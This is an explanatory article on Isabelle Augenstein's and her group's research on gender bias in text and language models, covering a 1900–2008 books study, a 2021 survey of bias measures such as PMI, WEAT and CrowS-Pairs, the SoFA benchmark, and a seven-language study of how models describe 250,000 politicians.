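# Isabelle Augenstein's research on gender bias in language processing and language models

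## Background: what gender bias in language means and how this research began

Gender bias in language is the tendency of speakers, writers, and software trained on their texts to treat people differently according to gender. For example, a newspaper might report a male minister's policies but a female minister's clothes. Sociolinguists have studied such differences for half a century, mostly in the laboratory or in fairly small collections of text. Computer scientists in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to handle human language, took up the subject later and could count these differences across billions of words.

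Isabelle Augenstein, a professor at the University of Copenhagen since 2022, leads CopeNLU, a research group that works on gender bias detection, fact-checking and question answering. Her research on gender bias began with a 2019 study of books, which she co-authored with Alexander Hoyle as first author. She also co-authored a 2021 survey of the field and a study of the words that language models associate with 250,000 politicians. Karolina Stańczak, Augenstein's doctoral student at the time, was first author of both.

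### Language models and how to probe them

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict words. A masked language model, of which BERT is the best-known example, predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. Given "The minister BLANK the bill on Tuesday", the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, perhaps 30 per cent to "signed", 20 per cent to "presented" and almost none to "ate". The words after the gap narrow the choice considerably, since almost any verb could follow "The minister".

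Researchers can use the same exercise to expose associations with gender. In her doctoral thesis, *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, Stańczak (2023) describes a procedure that Kurita and colleagues proposed in 2019. It uses a template, a fixed sentence with a blank, such as "BLANK is a programmer". In an invented example, the model gives "he" a probability of 60 per cent and "she" 15 per cent. Part of that difference may only reflect that "he" is the more common word, so the researcher hides the job as well and runs the model again. If "he" now gets 40 per cent and "she" 20 per cent, naming the job raised "he" by half and cut "she" by a quarter. The size of these changes measures how strongly the model associates the job with one gender.

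### Four senses of gender

In *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Stańczak and Augenstein (2021) distinguish four meanings of "gender" used in this literature. Grammatical gender is the sorting of nouns into classes that other words must agree with. The German word for stork is masculine, so "a beautiful stork" is *ein schöner Storch* even when the bird is female. Referential gender is the gender by which a speaker classifies the person being discussed, in English mostly through a pronoun, as in "the minister lost her seat". Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "father" or "waitress". Social gender covers roles, norms, expression and identity, for example the expectation that a mother rather than a father will stay home with a sick child.

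A word's grammatical gender can differ from the gender of the person it refers to. German *Mädchen*, "girl", is female in meaning but grammatically neuter. This complicates measuring bias in languages other than English, because a feminine ending on an adjective may reflect only agreement with a noun. In discussing her work on Czech, Slovak and Polish, Stańczak acknowledges that one cannot fully separate the effects.

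### Bias and harm

The survey adopts a definition of gender bias as systematic, unequal treatment based on gender. In the abstract of a keynote talk, printed in *The 5th Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2024), Augenstein describes it as a tendency to make assumptions based on gender rather than objective factors. The politicians study uses a looser definition than either, counting any systematic difference in the words a model produces for each gender, harmful or not. A looser definition makes bias easier to measure, but a positive result then proves less.

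Gender bias in a text can appear in how a sentence is constructed or in what it assumes. "A programmer must always carry his laptop with him" uses a male pronoun for a gender-neutral noun. "Mary must love dolls because all girls like playing with them" is grammatically unremarkable, and only a reader who knows the stereotype will notice the bias. Both examples come from the slides for Augenstein's 2024 keynote, *Quantifying Societal Biases Towards Entities*.

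The survey distinguishes two kinds of harm, following Crawford (2017). Representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed. It includes stereotypes, insults and the subtler habit of treating one group as the norm, as when a man is called a "politician" and a woman a "female politician". Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes opportunities or resources unfairly, as when a program that sorts job applications ranks women lower for no good reason. The studies of books and of politicians measure portrayal. Showing that women lose jobs as a result would require further evidence about a particular system in use.

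### The 2019 study of 3.5 million books

In *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* (2019), Hoyle, Lawrence Wolf-Sonkin, Hanna Wallach, Augenstein and Ryan Cotterell asked whether writers of English books describe men and women differently, and whether the difference is flattering.

Hoyle and colleagues used a collection that Goldberg and Orwant had made from about 3.5 million digitised books, containing 11 billion words, from the years 1900 to 2008. Goldberg and Orwant had run the text through a parser, a program that works out which words depend grammatically on which others. This let Hoyle and colleagues match adjectives to the nouns they describe, whereas counting the words near "woman" would also pick up adjectives that describe something else in the sentence. In "Waitresses giggled in one corner", for example, they could link "giggled" to its subject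 and break the subject down into a base form, "waiter", plus the features female and plural. They did this for 22 pairs of nouns, from man and woman to wizard and witch, and for "he" and "she". This produced roughly 37 million noun-adjective pairs, 41 million subject-verb pairs and 14 million verb-object pairs.

Male words occur about 63 million times in the corpus and female words about 30 million, so raw counts would show nearly any adjective more often with men. The team instead measured how far an adjective's use with one gender departs from what its general frequency would predict. "Baltimorean", the paper's example, should describe men and women at the same rate, while "pregnant" does not, for reasons unrelated to prejudice. "Brilliant" is more worrying, since earlier research had found that people use it less often for female professors than for male ones. To estimate these departures,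 the team built a latent-variable model, a statistical model that infers an unobserved quantity from the data, in this case the sentiment of each word. A sentiment lexicon, a list of words scored as positive, negative or neutral, guides the inference.

Among the positive adjectives that lean most towards women are "beautiful", "lovely", "chaste" and "fertile". Those that lean towards men include "just", "righteous", "rational" and "brave". Men are the typical subjects of the verbs "murder" and "threaten", and women of "giggle" and "gossip". The University of Copenhagen's press release *Women are beautiful, men rational* presented "beautiful" and "sexy" as two of the adjectives writers use most frequently for women, but the rankings do not measure frequency. Uncommon words such as "beauteous" and "sprightly" also make the list because writers so rarely apply them to men.

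The team also tested whether the pattern in these word lists could be due to chance. For each gender and sentiment, they took the 200 adjectives with the largest deviation and looked them up in an existing resource that divides adjectives' meanings among thirteen senses, such as body, feeling and behaviour. "Cute", for example, counts as 78 per cent body and 5 per cent feeling. They then used a permutation test to estimate how often randomly shuffled gender labels would produce a gap as large as the one observed. The adjectives for women concerned the body more often than those for men (p < 0.03), particularly among positive adjectives. According to the press release, positive and neutral adjectives for women concerned the body about twice as often, presumably within these lists and not across all the books. The results for verbs were weaker. Verbs with women as their subject also concerned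 the body more often, but the team found no significant difference in sense between verbs with women as their object and those with men.

They also found no significant difference in overall sentiment, except that adjectives for men were more often neutral. Writers did, however, praise women and men for different things.

Stańczak and Augenstein would say that a compliment can be a form of bias, and they appeal to the idea of benevolent sexism, a favourable attitude that is still sexist. If "attractive" is so strongly associated with women that it weakens their association with "professional", the compliment harms them. This mechanism is plausible, but the study of books did not test whether associations compete in this way.

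Hoyle and colleagues checked the rankings against human opinion. For 63 adjectives that a 1975 study had labelled as stereotypically male or female, the rank correlation with the model's output was 0.59. For a larger set of 300 adjectives with finer ratings, it fell to a modest 0.33. They attribute some of the mismatch to reporting bias, meaning that how often people write about something need not match how common it is or how common they believe it to be. In their corpus, only men are described as "effeminate", although people judge the word to be highly feminine.

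The authors acknowledged other weaknesses. They ignored who was writing and in what genre, and they pooled more than a century of books, although the portrayal of men and women certainly changed in that time. Augenstein adds in her keynote slides that the study recognised only two genders and examined common nouns rather than identifiable people. The choice of nouns probably affected the results too. The list includes emperors, dukes, knights and gods, which would explain why "feudal", "Merovingian" and "Capetian" are among the adjectives most typical of men.

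### From side project to doctorate

The study of books had no funding. In a 2020 University of Copenhagen news item, *Newly appointed Associate Professor will use machine learning to explain gender bias*, Augenstein called it "an informal collaboration" and said the researchers worked on it when they had time. The study attracted a good deal of press attention, and the Independent Research Fund Denmark then funded a continuation. According to Augenstein's *Curriculum Vitae*, the grant, titled "Detecting Gender-Biased Language on Social Media", was worth about 2.9 million Danish kroner and ran from January 2020 to December 2023.

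The new project would address two limits of the old one by studying named people, including politicians, and by covering several languages instead of only English. Augenstein wanted to know whether female politicians face more bias in conservative countries than in liberal ones, and whether some languages produce more bias simply because of their structure.

Stańczak began her doctorate on this grant in June 2020, with Augenstein as main supervisor and Cotterell as co-advisor. She submitted her thesis in November 2023, and it won the science faculty's prize for the best doctoral thesis. Its ten papers include the survey, in which Stańczak and Augenstein harshly criticize the field's methods. They also include the politicians study, which Stańczak wrote with Sagnik Ray Choudhury, Tiago Pimentel, Cotterell and Augenstein. The journal *PLOS ONE* published that study in November 2023.

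### Augenstein's public case

In the University Post's *Sexy women and brave men* (2019), Augenstein gave two reasons why the way old books describe women still matters. Developers train software on old text, such as a widely used collection of *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, and people still read old books and watch films set in the past. In the university's press release, she added that if employee recommendations describe men and women in different words, software that sorts job applications will let the difference influence who gets the job.

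Augenstein returned to the subject in the University of Copenhagen's *Our computers are sexist towards male and female politicians* in November 2021, when early results on politicians were out. She argued that language models that treat the genders differently can reinforce how people think and talk about one another. This, she said, is a problem if we want a society that describes politicians by their qualifications and their work. She proposed that people write more politely online and that developers train models on text with fewer sexist and racist terms, which in Denmark could come from the public broadcaster, DR. Two years earlier she had also mentioned forcing models to ignore or counteract bias.

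Politeness and better sources would reduce insults, but it is less clear that they would change the pattern in the books. "Beautiful" is a polite word, and most of those 3.5 million volumes had presumably passed an editor. A modern broadcaster's text may well show less of the pattern than a century of print, but someone would have to measure it to find out.

In her 2024 keynote, Augenstein argued that biases in text lead to biases in language models, which lead to biases in the applications developers build on them, and that those applications reinforce human biases. The evidence for these links is uneven. The study of books documents bias in text, and the politicians study examines models, but neither observed the people who use the applications. The claim that applications reinforce human biases therefore rests on other research or on plausibility.

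That keynote is the last talk on gender bias in her curriculum vitae, as of 2026. Most of her invited talks since then have been about factual errors and fact-checking, though one in May 2025 was about cultural biases in what language models write. She has continued to research gender bias. In July 2026, Amalie Brogaard Pauli, Maria Barrett, Max Müller-Eberstein, Augenstein and Ira Assent published a paper on stereotypical gender patterns in the persuasive language that models generate.

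## Choosing a measure: the 2021 survey and its criticisms

The study of books measured bias by the adjectives and verbs that writers use for men and women. Other researchers have counted wrong pronouns in translations or measured the distances between words inside a program, and these methods may give different results. Stańczak and Augenstein compared the methods in a survey they posted as a preprint in December 2021.

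Stańczak and Augenstein searched the ACL Anthology, an archive that covers almost all NLP venues, and the NeurIPS and FAccT conference papers for the keywords "gender bias", "gender" and "bias". They kept papers on gender bias available before June 2021 and discarded those that used "bias" in another sense. They then added social science work and other papers that these cited, for a total of 304. Most of this research was recent. The earliest paper in the Anthology dates from 2004, but 83 appeared in 2019 and 107 in 2020.

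### Which sentences to test with

Researchers can test a language program for bias with templates such as "He is a [job]" and "She is a [job]", which give them control because only one word changes. But people seldom write like that, and a program may behave differently on ordinary text.

Natural text is more realistic. The GAP dataset, for example, contains 8,908 Wikipedia examples in which a program must work out whom a pronoun refers to. But Wikipedia has its own biases. Chaloner and Maldonado found gender bias in a program they trained on GAP, so researchers who test a model on GAP cannot easily separate the model's bias from the data's.

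Some templates test whether a program can work out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients", the context shows that "she" is the physician. A program that picks the secretary has probably relied on a stereotype. Such sentences come from the WinoBias dataset. A similar dataset, Winogender, also includes gender-neutral pronouns.

Failing such a test is good evidence of bias, but Stańczak and Augenstein warn that passing it does not show that a program is unbiased. A program might link "she" to the physician every time and still describe female physicians by their looks, which the puzzle does not test.

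### What to count

To compare a word's use with one gender to what its general frequency would predict, as in the study of books, researchers commonly use pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(gender, word) = ln [ P(gender, word) / (P(gender) × P(word)) ]

Suppose half the adjectives in a text describe women, and 1 per cent of all adjectives are "lovely". If gender made no difference, "lovely" applied to women would account for 0.5 per cent of the adjectives. If the real figure is 0.8 per cent, the PMI is ln 1.6, or about 0.47. PMI works for any number of genders, but it does not distinguish a harmless association, such as "pregnant", from an insulting one, such as "hysterical".

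Researchers often measure gender bias in text by sentiment, counting how many of the words are favourable. Stańczak and Augenstein object that sentiment reveals hostile bias but misses benevolent bias. Word lists that score dominance (strong or weak) and agency (active or passive) can detect some benevolent bias, such as in a novel that describes its female characters warmly but always as passive.

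When a question has a right answer, researchers can measure bias by counting mistakes. For example, a program makes an error if it translates "the doctor finished her shift" into German with a male doctor, and researchers can compare error rates for women and men. This method is simple, but it can't be used for sentences that have no right answer, and it detects bias only where bias causes errors. Stańczak and Augenstein also worry that it turns the search for bias into a way of improving performance.

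### A worked example: translating Korean pronouns

Korean speakers can refer to someone as *kyay*, which means either "he" or "she", but an English translator usually has to choose one. In *On Measuring Gender Bias in Translation of Gender-neutral Pronouns*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2019) put 735 occupations and 324 favourable or unfavourable descriptions into short Korean sentences about a person of unstated gender. They varied the formality and politeness to produce 4,236 sentences, which they ran through three commercial translation systems.

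For each set of sentences they recorded the share that came out as female (p_f), male (p_m) and neutral (p_n). Their translation gender bias index is the average over the sets of

√(p_f × p_m + p_n)

Despite its name, a higher index means less bias. For a single set, it works out as follows:

| Translator's output | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All neutral ("the person") | √1 | 1 |
| Half female, half male | √(0.5 × 0.5) | 0.5 |
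| 25% neutral, 75% male | √0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10% female, 90% male | √(0.1 × 0.9) | 0.3 |
| All male | √0 | 0 |

Under the formula, neutral wording is the fairest translation, and an even split between "he" and "she" is the fairest option for a translator that never uses neutral wording. A translator that writes "he" three times out of four and "the person" otherwise gets the same score as one that uses "he" and "she" equally, though many people would not consider them equally fair. Neutral wording may also not be what the speaker wanted. *Gender Inflected or Bias Inflicted* (2023), which applies the index to Hindi, points out that the source language sometimes leaves gender unmarked, and that showing the user every version is then more practical.

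The totals also don't show who gets which pronoun. A translator that makes every engineer "he" and every nurse "she" would score 0.5 on a balanced list of jobs, the same as one that chooses between the two pronouns at random. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that more female pronouns may mean either that a translator defaults to men less often or that it has picked up a stereotype about women.

In the 2019 test, Google's translator scored 0.30 on the index, Naver's Papago 0.25 and Kakao's 0.12. Google's translator rendered the person as female in 20 per cent of the sentences with *kyay*, but in none of the 2,118 with a more formal Korean phrase for "the person". Stańczak and Augenstein consider the index suitable where the main risk is defaulting to men, which seems right.

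### The Word Embedding Association Test

Many language programs represent each word as a vector, or list of numbers, called a word embedding. Words used in similar contexts have vectors that lie close together. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) to look for stereotypes in these embeddings. The test is modelled on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts. For example, people pair flowers with pleasant words faster than they pair insects with pleasant words. WEAT replaces reaction time with the similarity of two vectors, measured by the cosine of the angle between them.

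To test whether a program associates men with careers and women with families, a researcher draws up four lists: male names, female names, career words and family words. The researcher takes each name's average similarity to the career words and subtracts its average similarity to the family words. In an invented example, "John" gets 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 and "Amy" gets 0.22 − 0.32 = −0.10. The researcher averages these results for each list of names and subtracts one average from the other, which here gives 0.20. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation of the results across all the names gives the effect size, which lies between −2 and 2. Finally, the researcher runs a permutation test, as in the study of books, by shuffling the names between the two lists.

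Stańczak and Augenstein advise caution about the results. They cite Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), who prove in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that WEAT tends to overestimate bias. One flaw comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which is always half the difference when each list has a single name, as above. The effect size is then 2 or −2, however small the difference. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose words that made "door" significantly more male than "curtain" ("masculine" and "feminine"), then others that made it significantly more female ("woman" and "man"). The original flowers test used 25 words in each list, which makes such manipulation much harder, so the example shows the risk of short lists more than it refutes published results.

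The other flaw affects long lists too. A vector's length depends on how common the word is, and the cosine divides by that length. A neutral word will therefore look equally close to "man" and "woman" only if those two words are equally common in the training text. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this is roughly true of pairs like "boy" and "girl", but it is not true of names. According to *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022), a WEAT score that looked like prejudice against Black Americans reflected how rare Black names were in the text. A gender test that relies on names could go wrong in the same way.

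### CrowS-Pairs

Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) designed *CrowS-Pairs*, a test for masked language models such as BERT. They paid crowdworkers in the United States to write a sentence that expresses or violates a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, and to copy it, changing only the words that identify the group. In one pair, a sentence describes an important discovery, "one you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and the other sentence replaces "female" with "male". Five other workers checked each pair. Of the 2,000 pairs, the researchers kept 1,508, including 262 about gender.

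To compare the two sentences, the researcher hides each word they share in turn, such as "discovery", and records the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct word. The researcher adds up the results for each sentence, one containing "female" and the other "male". These two words are never hidden, because one may be more common than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotypical sentence has the higher total, and Nangia and colleagues regard 50 as ideal. On the gender pairs, BERT scored 58.0 and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, scored 57.3 and 64.9.

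With only 262 pairs, chance can move a score by about six points either way, so BERT and RoBERTa are barely outside that range, and the gap between them is too small to be meaningful. The score also ignores how strong each preference is. A model with strong stereotypes in half the pairs and equally strong reversed ones in the other half would still get the ideal score of 50. Nangia and colleagues say an unbiased model should also have only slight preferences.

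Stańczak and Augenstein call CrowS-Pairs a significant starting point, but object that measures of this kind cover only stereotypes. They also mistakenly describe it as template-based. Crowdworkers wrote their own sentences, which let in grammatical errors. One published example reads "People from the Canada smell strongly of perfume", and a model might well score the paired sentence, about the Middle East, higher because its grammar is correct.

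Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined CrowS-Pairs and three other benchmarks, including WinoBias and Winogender, and found that it is often unclear what such datasets measure. Researchers have kept using them. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) describes an attempt to reduce the considerable noise in CrowS-Pairs and a similar dataset, StereoSet.

### Four limitations

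Stańczak and Augenstein conclude that most researchers treat gender as binary, work on English, release new models without testing them for bias, and define bias too narrowly. They do not count how many of the 304 papers have each fault, so their evidence consists of examples.

Ten of the eleven datasets in the survey's main table cover only women and men. The exception is Winogender, although the table appears to have swapped its label with that of WinoBias. This matters because programs handle non-binary pronouns less well than "he" and "she", and a researcher who tests only those two will miss the difference.

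Another of the survey's tables shows the focus on English, since all eight of its word lists are in English. Results for English may not hold for other languages. One study of word embeddings found that the Spanish word for a male lawyer, *abogado*, was closer to the English "lawyer" than the word for a female lawyer, *abogada*. An English-only study could not have found this, because English uses one word for both. Stańczak and Augenstein's study of politicians in seven languages was partly a response to this gap, and *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) has since applied tests like WEAT to other European languages. But progress has been slow. *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models*, by Gupta, Venkit and colleagues (2024), reviewed 273 papers from before 2024, nearly half of them on gender, and found that over 90 per cent focused on English. A newer survey of datasets, *Datasets for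 Fairness in Language Models* (2025), also criticises CrowS-Pairs for its focus on the United States, and adds that short, isolated sentences miss bias that appears only in context.

Stańczak and Augenstein point out that the papers introducing BERT, GPT-2 and several other models between 2018 and 2020 included no study of bias, though the GPT-3 paper did. Other researchers found the biases later, when people were already using the models. Stańczak and Augenstein want developers to test for bias early and reviewers to demand a discussion of ethics. This is the most dated of their criticisms, since it concerns a handful of old models and practice may have changed.

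Narrow definitions make results hard to reconcile. Some researchers found that bias grows with the size of a model, while another team found that compressed models are often more biased than the originals. The politicians study found no significant effect of size. Since each team used its own measure, it is hard to tell whether the results differ because of the models or only because of the measures.

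Gupta and colleagues report that researchers have since shifted from measures like WEAT, which require access to a model's internals, to testing the model's output, often with templates. WEAT's flaws therefore matter less than they did in 2021, and the artificiality of templates matters more.

### Is the research "fundamentally flawed"?

Stańczak and Augenstein use this phrase in their abstract, introduction and conclusion. In their detailed discussion, they make the milder claim that researchers use measures inconsistently and rarely combine them, and their examples support it well. No single measure captures gender bias as a whole, and scores from different papers are hard to compare. But narrower findings can hold despite this criticism. ALBERT's score of 64.9 is evidence that the model has learned some American stereotypes about gender, even if it is weak evidence of how ALBERT would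 treat a job applicant.

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), whose critique the survey extends, offers a better argument for the strong wording. Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on bias of all kinds in NLP systems and, unlike Stańczak and Augenstein, counted how many had each problem. About 16 per cent of the papers gave only vague reasons for the work or none, and about a third expressed no ethical concern, often focusing on performance instead. Thirty papers cited the unfair distribution of jobs or resources as a motive, yet only four of the 146 proposed a way to measure or reduce it. A typical paper might warn about hiring software and then measure the distance between words. This is a fundamental flaw because measuring that distance more accurately would not fix it.

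Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to state which behaviour harms whom and why, to draw on fields such as sociolinguistics, and to learn from the people affected. Stańczak and Augenstein put more emphasis on standard benchmarks. These aims can conflict, because researchers who choose a benchmark before defining the harm will get comparable scores for something nobody has defined. The 2021 study of four benchmarks suggests this had already begun.

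### Social Bias Probing

Augenstein's group has since built its own benchmark, SoFA (Social Fairness). In *Social Bias Probing*, Marchiori Manerba, Stańczak and colleagues (2023) took 11,349 stereotypes from an annotated collection of offensive social media posts. They replaced the group each stereotype was about with others from a list of 408 groups defined by gender, religion, disability or nationality. For example, "stir up drama" becomes "Women stir up drama", "Men stir up drama" and "Non-binary people stir up drama". This yields about 1.49 million test sentences.

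The score is based on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. The word "Taoists" may be unexpected whatever follows it, so the researchers divide the perplexity of the whole sentence by that of the group's name alone. They take the logarithm of this ratio and calculate its variance between groups for each stereotype, then average the variances within each category and finally over the four categories. A score of zero means that, for the model, each stereotype is equally plausible for every group. This could be true of insults too, so the score measures unequal treatment and not hostility.

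The team tested ten models, two sizes from each of five families, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. Religion produced the largest differences in all but one model, and nationality usually produced the smallest. For gender, several models associated stereotypes disproportionately with non-binary and trans people, which comparing only women and men would have missed.

SoFA ranked the models very differently from the older benchmarks. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet score 0.911 against each other, but SoFA scores −0.022 against each of them. The larger Llama 2 model was the most biased of the ten on both older tests but only fifth on SoFA. Marchiori Manerba and colleagues infer that models contain a broader range of biases than researchers had recognised. The rankings may also differ because the tests measure different things. CrowS-Pairs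 measures whether a model leans towards a stereotype, while SoFA measures how unequally it treats groups, in any direction.

The method may explain part of the ranking. Two sizes of the same model, BLOOM, came first and ninth, which is odd if the score mainly reflects prejudice in the training text. To compare models, the researchers assume, without testing it, that one model's perplexities are a constant multiple of another's. If a model's perplexities vary more on any text, it will look more biased than it is.

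SoFA goes well beyond two genders, but it is still in English and its stereotypes come largely from an American point of view. Augenstein and her colleagues recommend reporting results for each group rather than relying on a single overall score. They also call for people from those groups to judge whether the stereotypes are ones they face, and for further tests of whether the scores match harm in real applications.

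## Running the measurement: 250,000 politicians in seven languages

Stańczak and Augenstein object to bias research that covers only English and relies on artificial sentences. In *Quantifying gender bias towards politicians in cross-lingual language models*, Stańczak, Ray Choudhury and colleagues (2023) tested models in seven languages and reduced the test sentence to a name with a blank beside it. They took their statistical method from the 2019 study of books.

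### The names

The team collected the names and genders of about 250,000 politicians born in the twentieth century from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit. They did this in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The English list has 206,493 men, 44,703 women and 66 others, and the proportions are similar in the other languages. Most politicians are men, but the imbalance may also be partly due to Wikipedia, where notable women are less likely than notable men to have a page.

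Wikidata distinguishes twelve genders, two of which are for animals that had run for office. The team removed the animals and put everyone not labelled male or female into one group called "non-binary". This name is misleading because Wikidata lists 55 of the 67 people in the group as transgender women and only four as non-binary, according to an appendix in Stańczak's thesis.

### A gap beside the name

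For each politician, the researchers gave the model an input such as "BLANK Angela Merkel" and recorded the words to which it assigned the highest probability in the gap. In Arabic, French and Spanish, where adjectives usually follow the noun, they put the gap after the name.

They avoided a full sentence because its wording can influence the answer, especially in translation. "Angela Merkel is BLANK" seems neutral in English, but Spanish has two verbs for "is", *ser* for lasting qualities and *estar* for temporary states, so a template with *está* favours adjectives of the second kind. The verb can also change what an adjective means. *Obama está bueno* implies that Obama is good-looking, not that he is a good man.

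The researchers kept only adjectives and verbs, which they identified using text that linguists had annotated for grammar. They then reduced each word to its base form, so that French *belle* for women and *beau* for men would not count as bias. They used the 20 most probable adjectives for each English name and the 100 most probable for each name in the other languages, because they expected English models to produce a wider range of words and wanted vocabularies of similar size. For verbs, they used the 20 most probable in every language.

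The bare gap before a surname can hold a first name, which may be why "bella", "misty" and "stormy", all women's names, are among the words most typical of female politicians. The reduction to base forms was also imperfect. The Spanish results for women include *fundadora* ("founder") and *amiga* ("friend"), feminine forms that should have been reduced to masculine ones.

It is also unclear how much the models had learned about these people. BERT splits "Narendra Modi" into five fragments, so nobody can look the name up in its vocabulary. Stańczak and colleagues assume that the names occurred in the training text because every politician has a Wikipedia page in at least one of the seven languages. But a page in Hindi would not help a model trained only on English. For an obscure politician, a model may have little information beyond the name, which often signals ethnicity and country as well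 as gender. The researchers acknowledge that racial bias may therefore affect their results.

As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with the 10,000 politicians Wikipedia mentions most in each language, and the words were no more or less negative than for the full list. If the models were drawing on what they had learned about individual politicians, one might expect fame to make some difference.

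The team tested eleven English-only models from the BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, XLNet and BERTweet families. They also listed five multilingual models: multilingual BERT and two sizes each of XLM and XLM-RoBERTa. The paper sometimes refers to six, probably because the researchers ran multilingual BERT both with and without capital letters.

### What PMI can and cannot reach

The first measure was PMI, whose formula can also be written as

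PMI(gender, word) = ln [ P(gender | word) / P(gender) ]

Here P(gender | word) is the share of the word's uses that are for that gender, and P(gender) is the gender's share of all uses. The paper doesn't work out how having so many more men affects PMI, but its counts allow an estimate. Women are 17.8 per cent of the English names. If every name contributes the same number of words, the highest possible female PMI is ln(1/0.178), or about 1.73, for a word that models use only for women. The highest possible male PMI is only about 0.20, because men are 82.2 per cent of the names.

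| Share of the word's uses that go to women | Female PMI | Male PMI | Published word with these scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.73 | minus infinity | |
| 80% | 1.50 | −1.41 | "beautiful" (1.5, −1.4) |
| 50% | 1.03 | −0.50 | |
| 17.8% | 0 | 0 | |
| 0.6% | −3.39 | 0.19 | "capitalist" (−3.4, 0.2) |

A word that models use the same number of times for women and men has a PMI of +1.03 for women and −0.50 for men. These scores are correct because there are over four times as many men, so the word is much more common per woman. But a male PMI of 0.2 looks negligible even when more than 99 per cent of a word's uses are for men, as with "capitalist".

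The same arithmetic shows why the results for the non-binary group are unusable. The adjective most typical of this group, "smaller", has a PMI of 5.8. A word would get that score if models produced it for only twelve politicians and one of them happened to be in the group. Stańczak and colleagues found no pattern for this group, attributed this to the lack of data, and left the group out of the rest of the analysis.

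### Adding sentiment

Because PMI ignores sentiment, the team also adapted the latent-variable model from the study of books. Its main formula is

P(word, gender, sentiment) = P(word | sentiment, gender) × P(sentiment | gender) × P(gender)

The model describes an imaginary process that first picks a gender, then a positive, negative or neutral sentiment at the rate typical of that gender, and finally a word that suits both. Since nobody observes the sentiment, the model adds up the probabilities for all three sentiments.

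The choice of word depends on two numbers:

P(word | sentiment, gender) ∝ exp(m + η)

The first, m, reflects how common the word is in general. The second, the deviation η, measures how much a particular gender and sentiment raise or lower the word's probability. "Beautiful" has a deviation of 3.2 as a positive word for women, which multiplies its weight by e^3.2, or about 25, before the model rescales all the weights into probabilities that add up to 1. "Bold" has a deviation of 1.4 for men, which multiplies its weight by about 4.

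The researchers fitted these numbers to the generated words with two penalties. One applies when the sentiment the model infers departs from a sentiment lexicon, and the other pushes small deviations towards zero. They averaged the results over 40 combinations of penalty strengths, so the findings do not depend on a single setting. Without sentiment and the penalties, ranking words by deviation would be the same as ranking them by PMI.

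### The English word lists

Both methods gave similar results for the English-only models. The adjectives most typical of women include "blonde", "fragile", "beautiful", "lovely", "pregnant" and "divorced". For men, PMI picks out political labels such as "bolshevik" and "capitalist". The latent-variable model's positive words for men include "bold", "renowned", "mighty" and "independent".

Some of these differences have innocent explanations. Most Bolshevik politicians, for example, were men. "Divorced" is harder to explain away, since men divorce too.

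The team also sorted the 100 adjectives with the largest deviations for each gender into the thirteen senses used in the study of books. In some models, the negative adjectives for men more often concerned feelings ("angry"), and the positive ones more often concerned the mind ("intelligent"). Hoyle and colleagues had found neither pattern in books. Their main result was that adjectives for women more often concerned the body, but the team reported no significant difference in body adjectives for politicians. The team's claim that models describe women by their appearance therefore rests on reading the adjective lists, which support it fairly well for English. For Spanish, the ten leading positive adjectives for women include *bonito* ("pretty"), but also *paciente* ("patient"), *activo* ("active") and *brillante* ("brilliant").

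### Do "male" words apply to everyone?

Stańczak and colleagues also conclude that models often use typically male words, such as "dead" and "designated", for women too, but seldom use typically female words for men. They infer this from the deviations, which range from 2.9 to 3.4 in the English lists for women but only from 1.0 to 1.5 in those for men. The pattern would fit the habit of treating men as the norm.

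The shortage of women in the data probably explains much of this gap. Deviations are closely related to PMI, and the maximum PMI is about 1.5 higher for women than for men, while the highest deviations differ by about 1.9. A low deviation for a male word is therefore weak evidence that models also use the word for women, as "capitalist" shows.

The PMI results provide better evidence. Subtracting a word's male PMI from its female PMI cancels the imbalance, and 13 of the 15 adjectives with the largest differences lean towards women. But a word that models produce only for men has a female PMI of minus infinity, so it would not appear in a list of finite scores. Stańczak's thesis records that one version of multilingual BERT produced 714 different English adjectives for men and 628 for women, so at least 86 occurred only with men. Repeating the analysis with equal numbers of women and men would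 be a simple way to test whether the asymmetry is real.

### Results by language

To compare languages, the team took the 100 adjectives most typical of each gender and calculated what share were negative, neutral or positive. They then used analysis of variance, a method that estimates how much each factor shifts an average, to separate the effects of language, model family and model size. Adding the estimated shift for each language to the baseline gives these percentages for multilingual BERT:

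| Language | Negative, men | Negative, women | Positive, men | Positive, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31.0 | 32.7 | 40.1 | 34.7 |
| Chinese | 27.9 | 27.1 | 46.4 | 45.3 |
| English | 40.1 | 30.2 | 18.5 | 24.7 |
| French | 33.4 | 38.9 | 32.4 | 31.2 |
| Hindi | 29.9 | 34.6 | 32.1 | 30.3 |
| Russian | 29.4 | 30.4 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
| Spanish | 27.9 | 29.4 | 48.2 | 41.3 |

In English, the words for men are clearly more negative than those for women. In Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish, the words for women are more negative and less positive. In Russian, women get slightly more negative words and slightly more positive ones, and Chinese shows almost no difference.

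One figure in this table is a correction. The paper gives the shift for positive words about women in French as −0.350, which is almost certainly missing a zero after the decimal point. That value would make the share of positive words slightly negative. The three shifts for each gender should also add up to zero, because the shares always add up to 100 per cent, and this requires a value of about −0.035.

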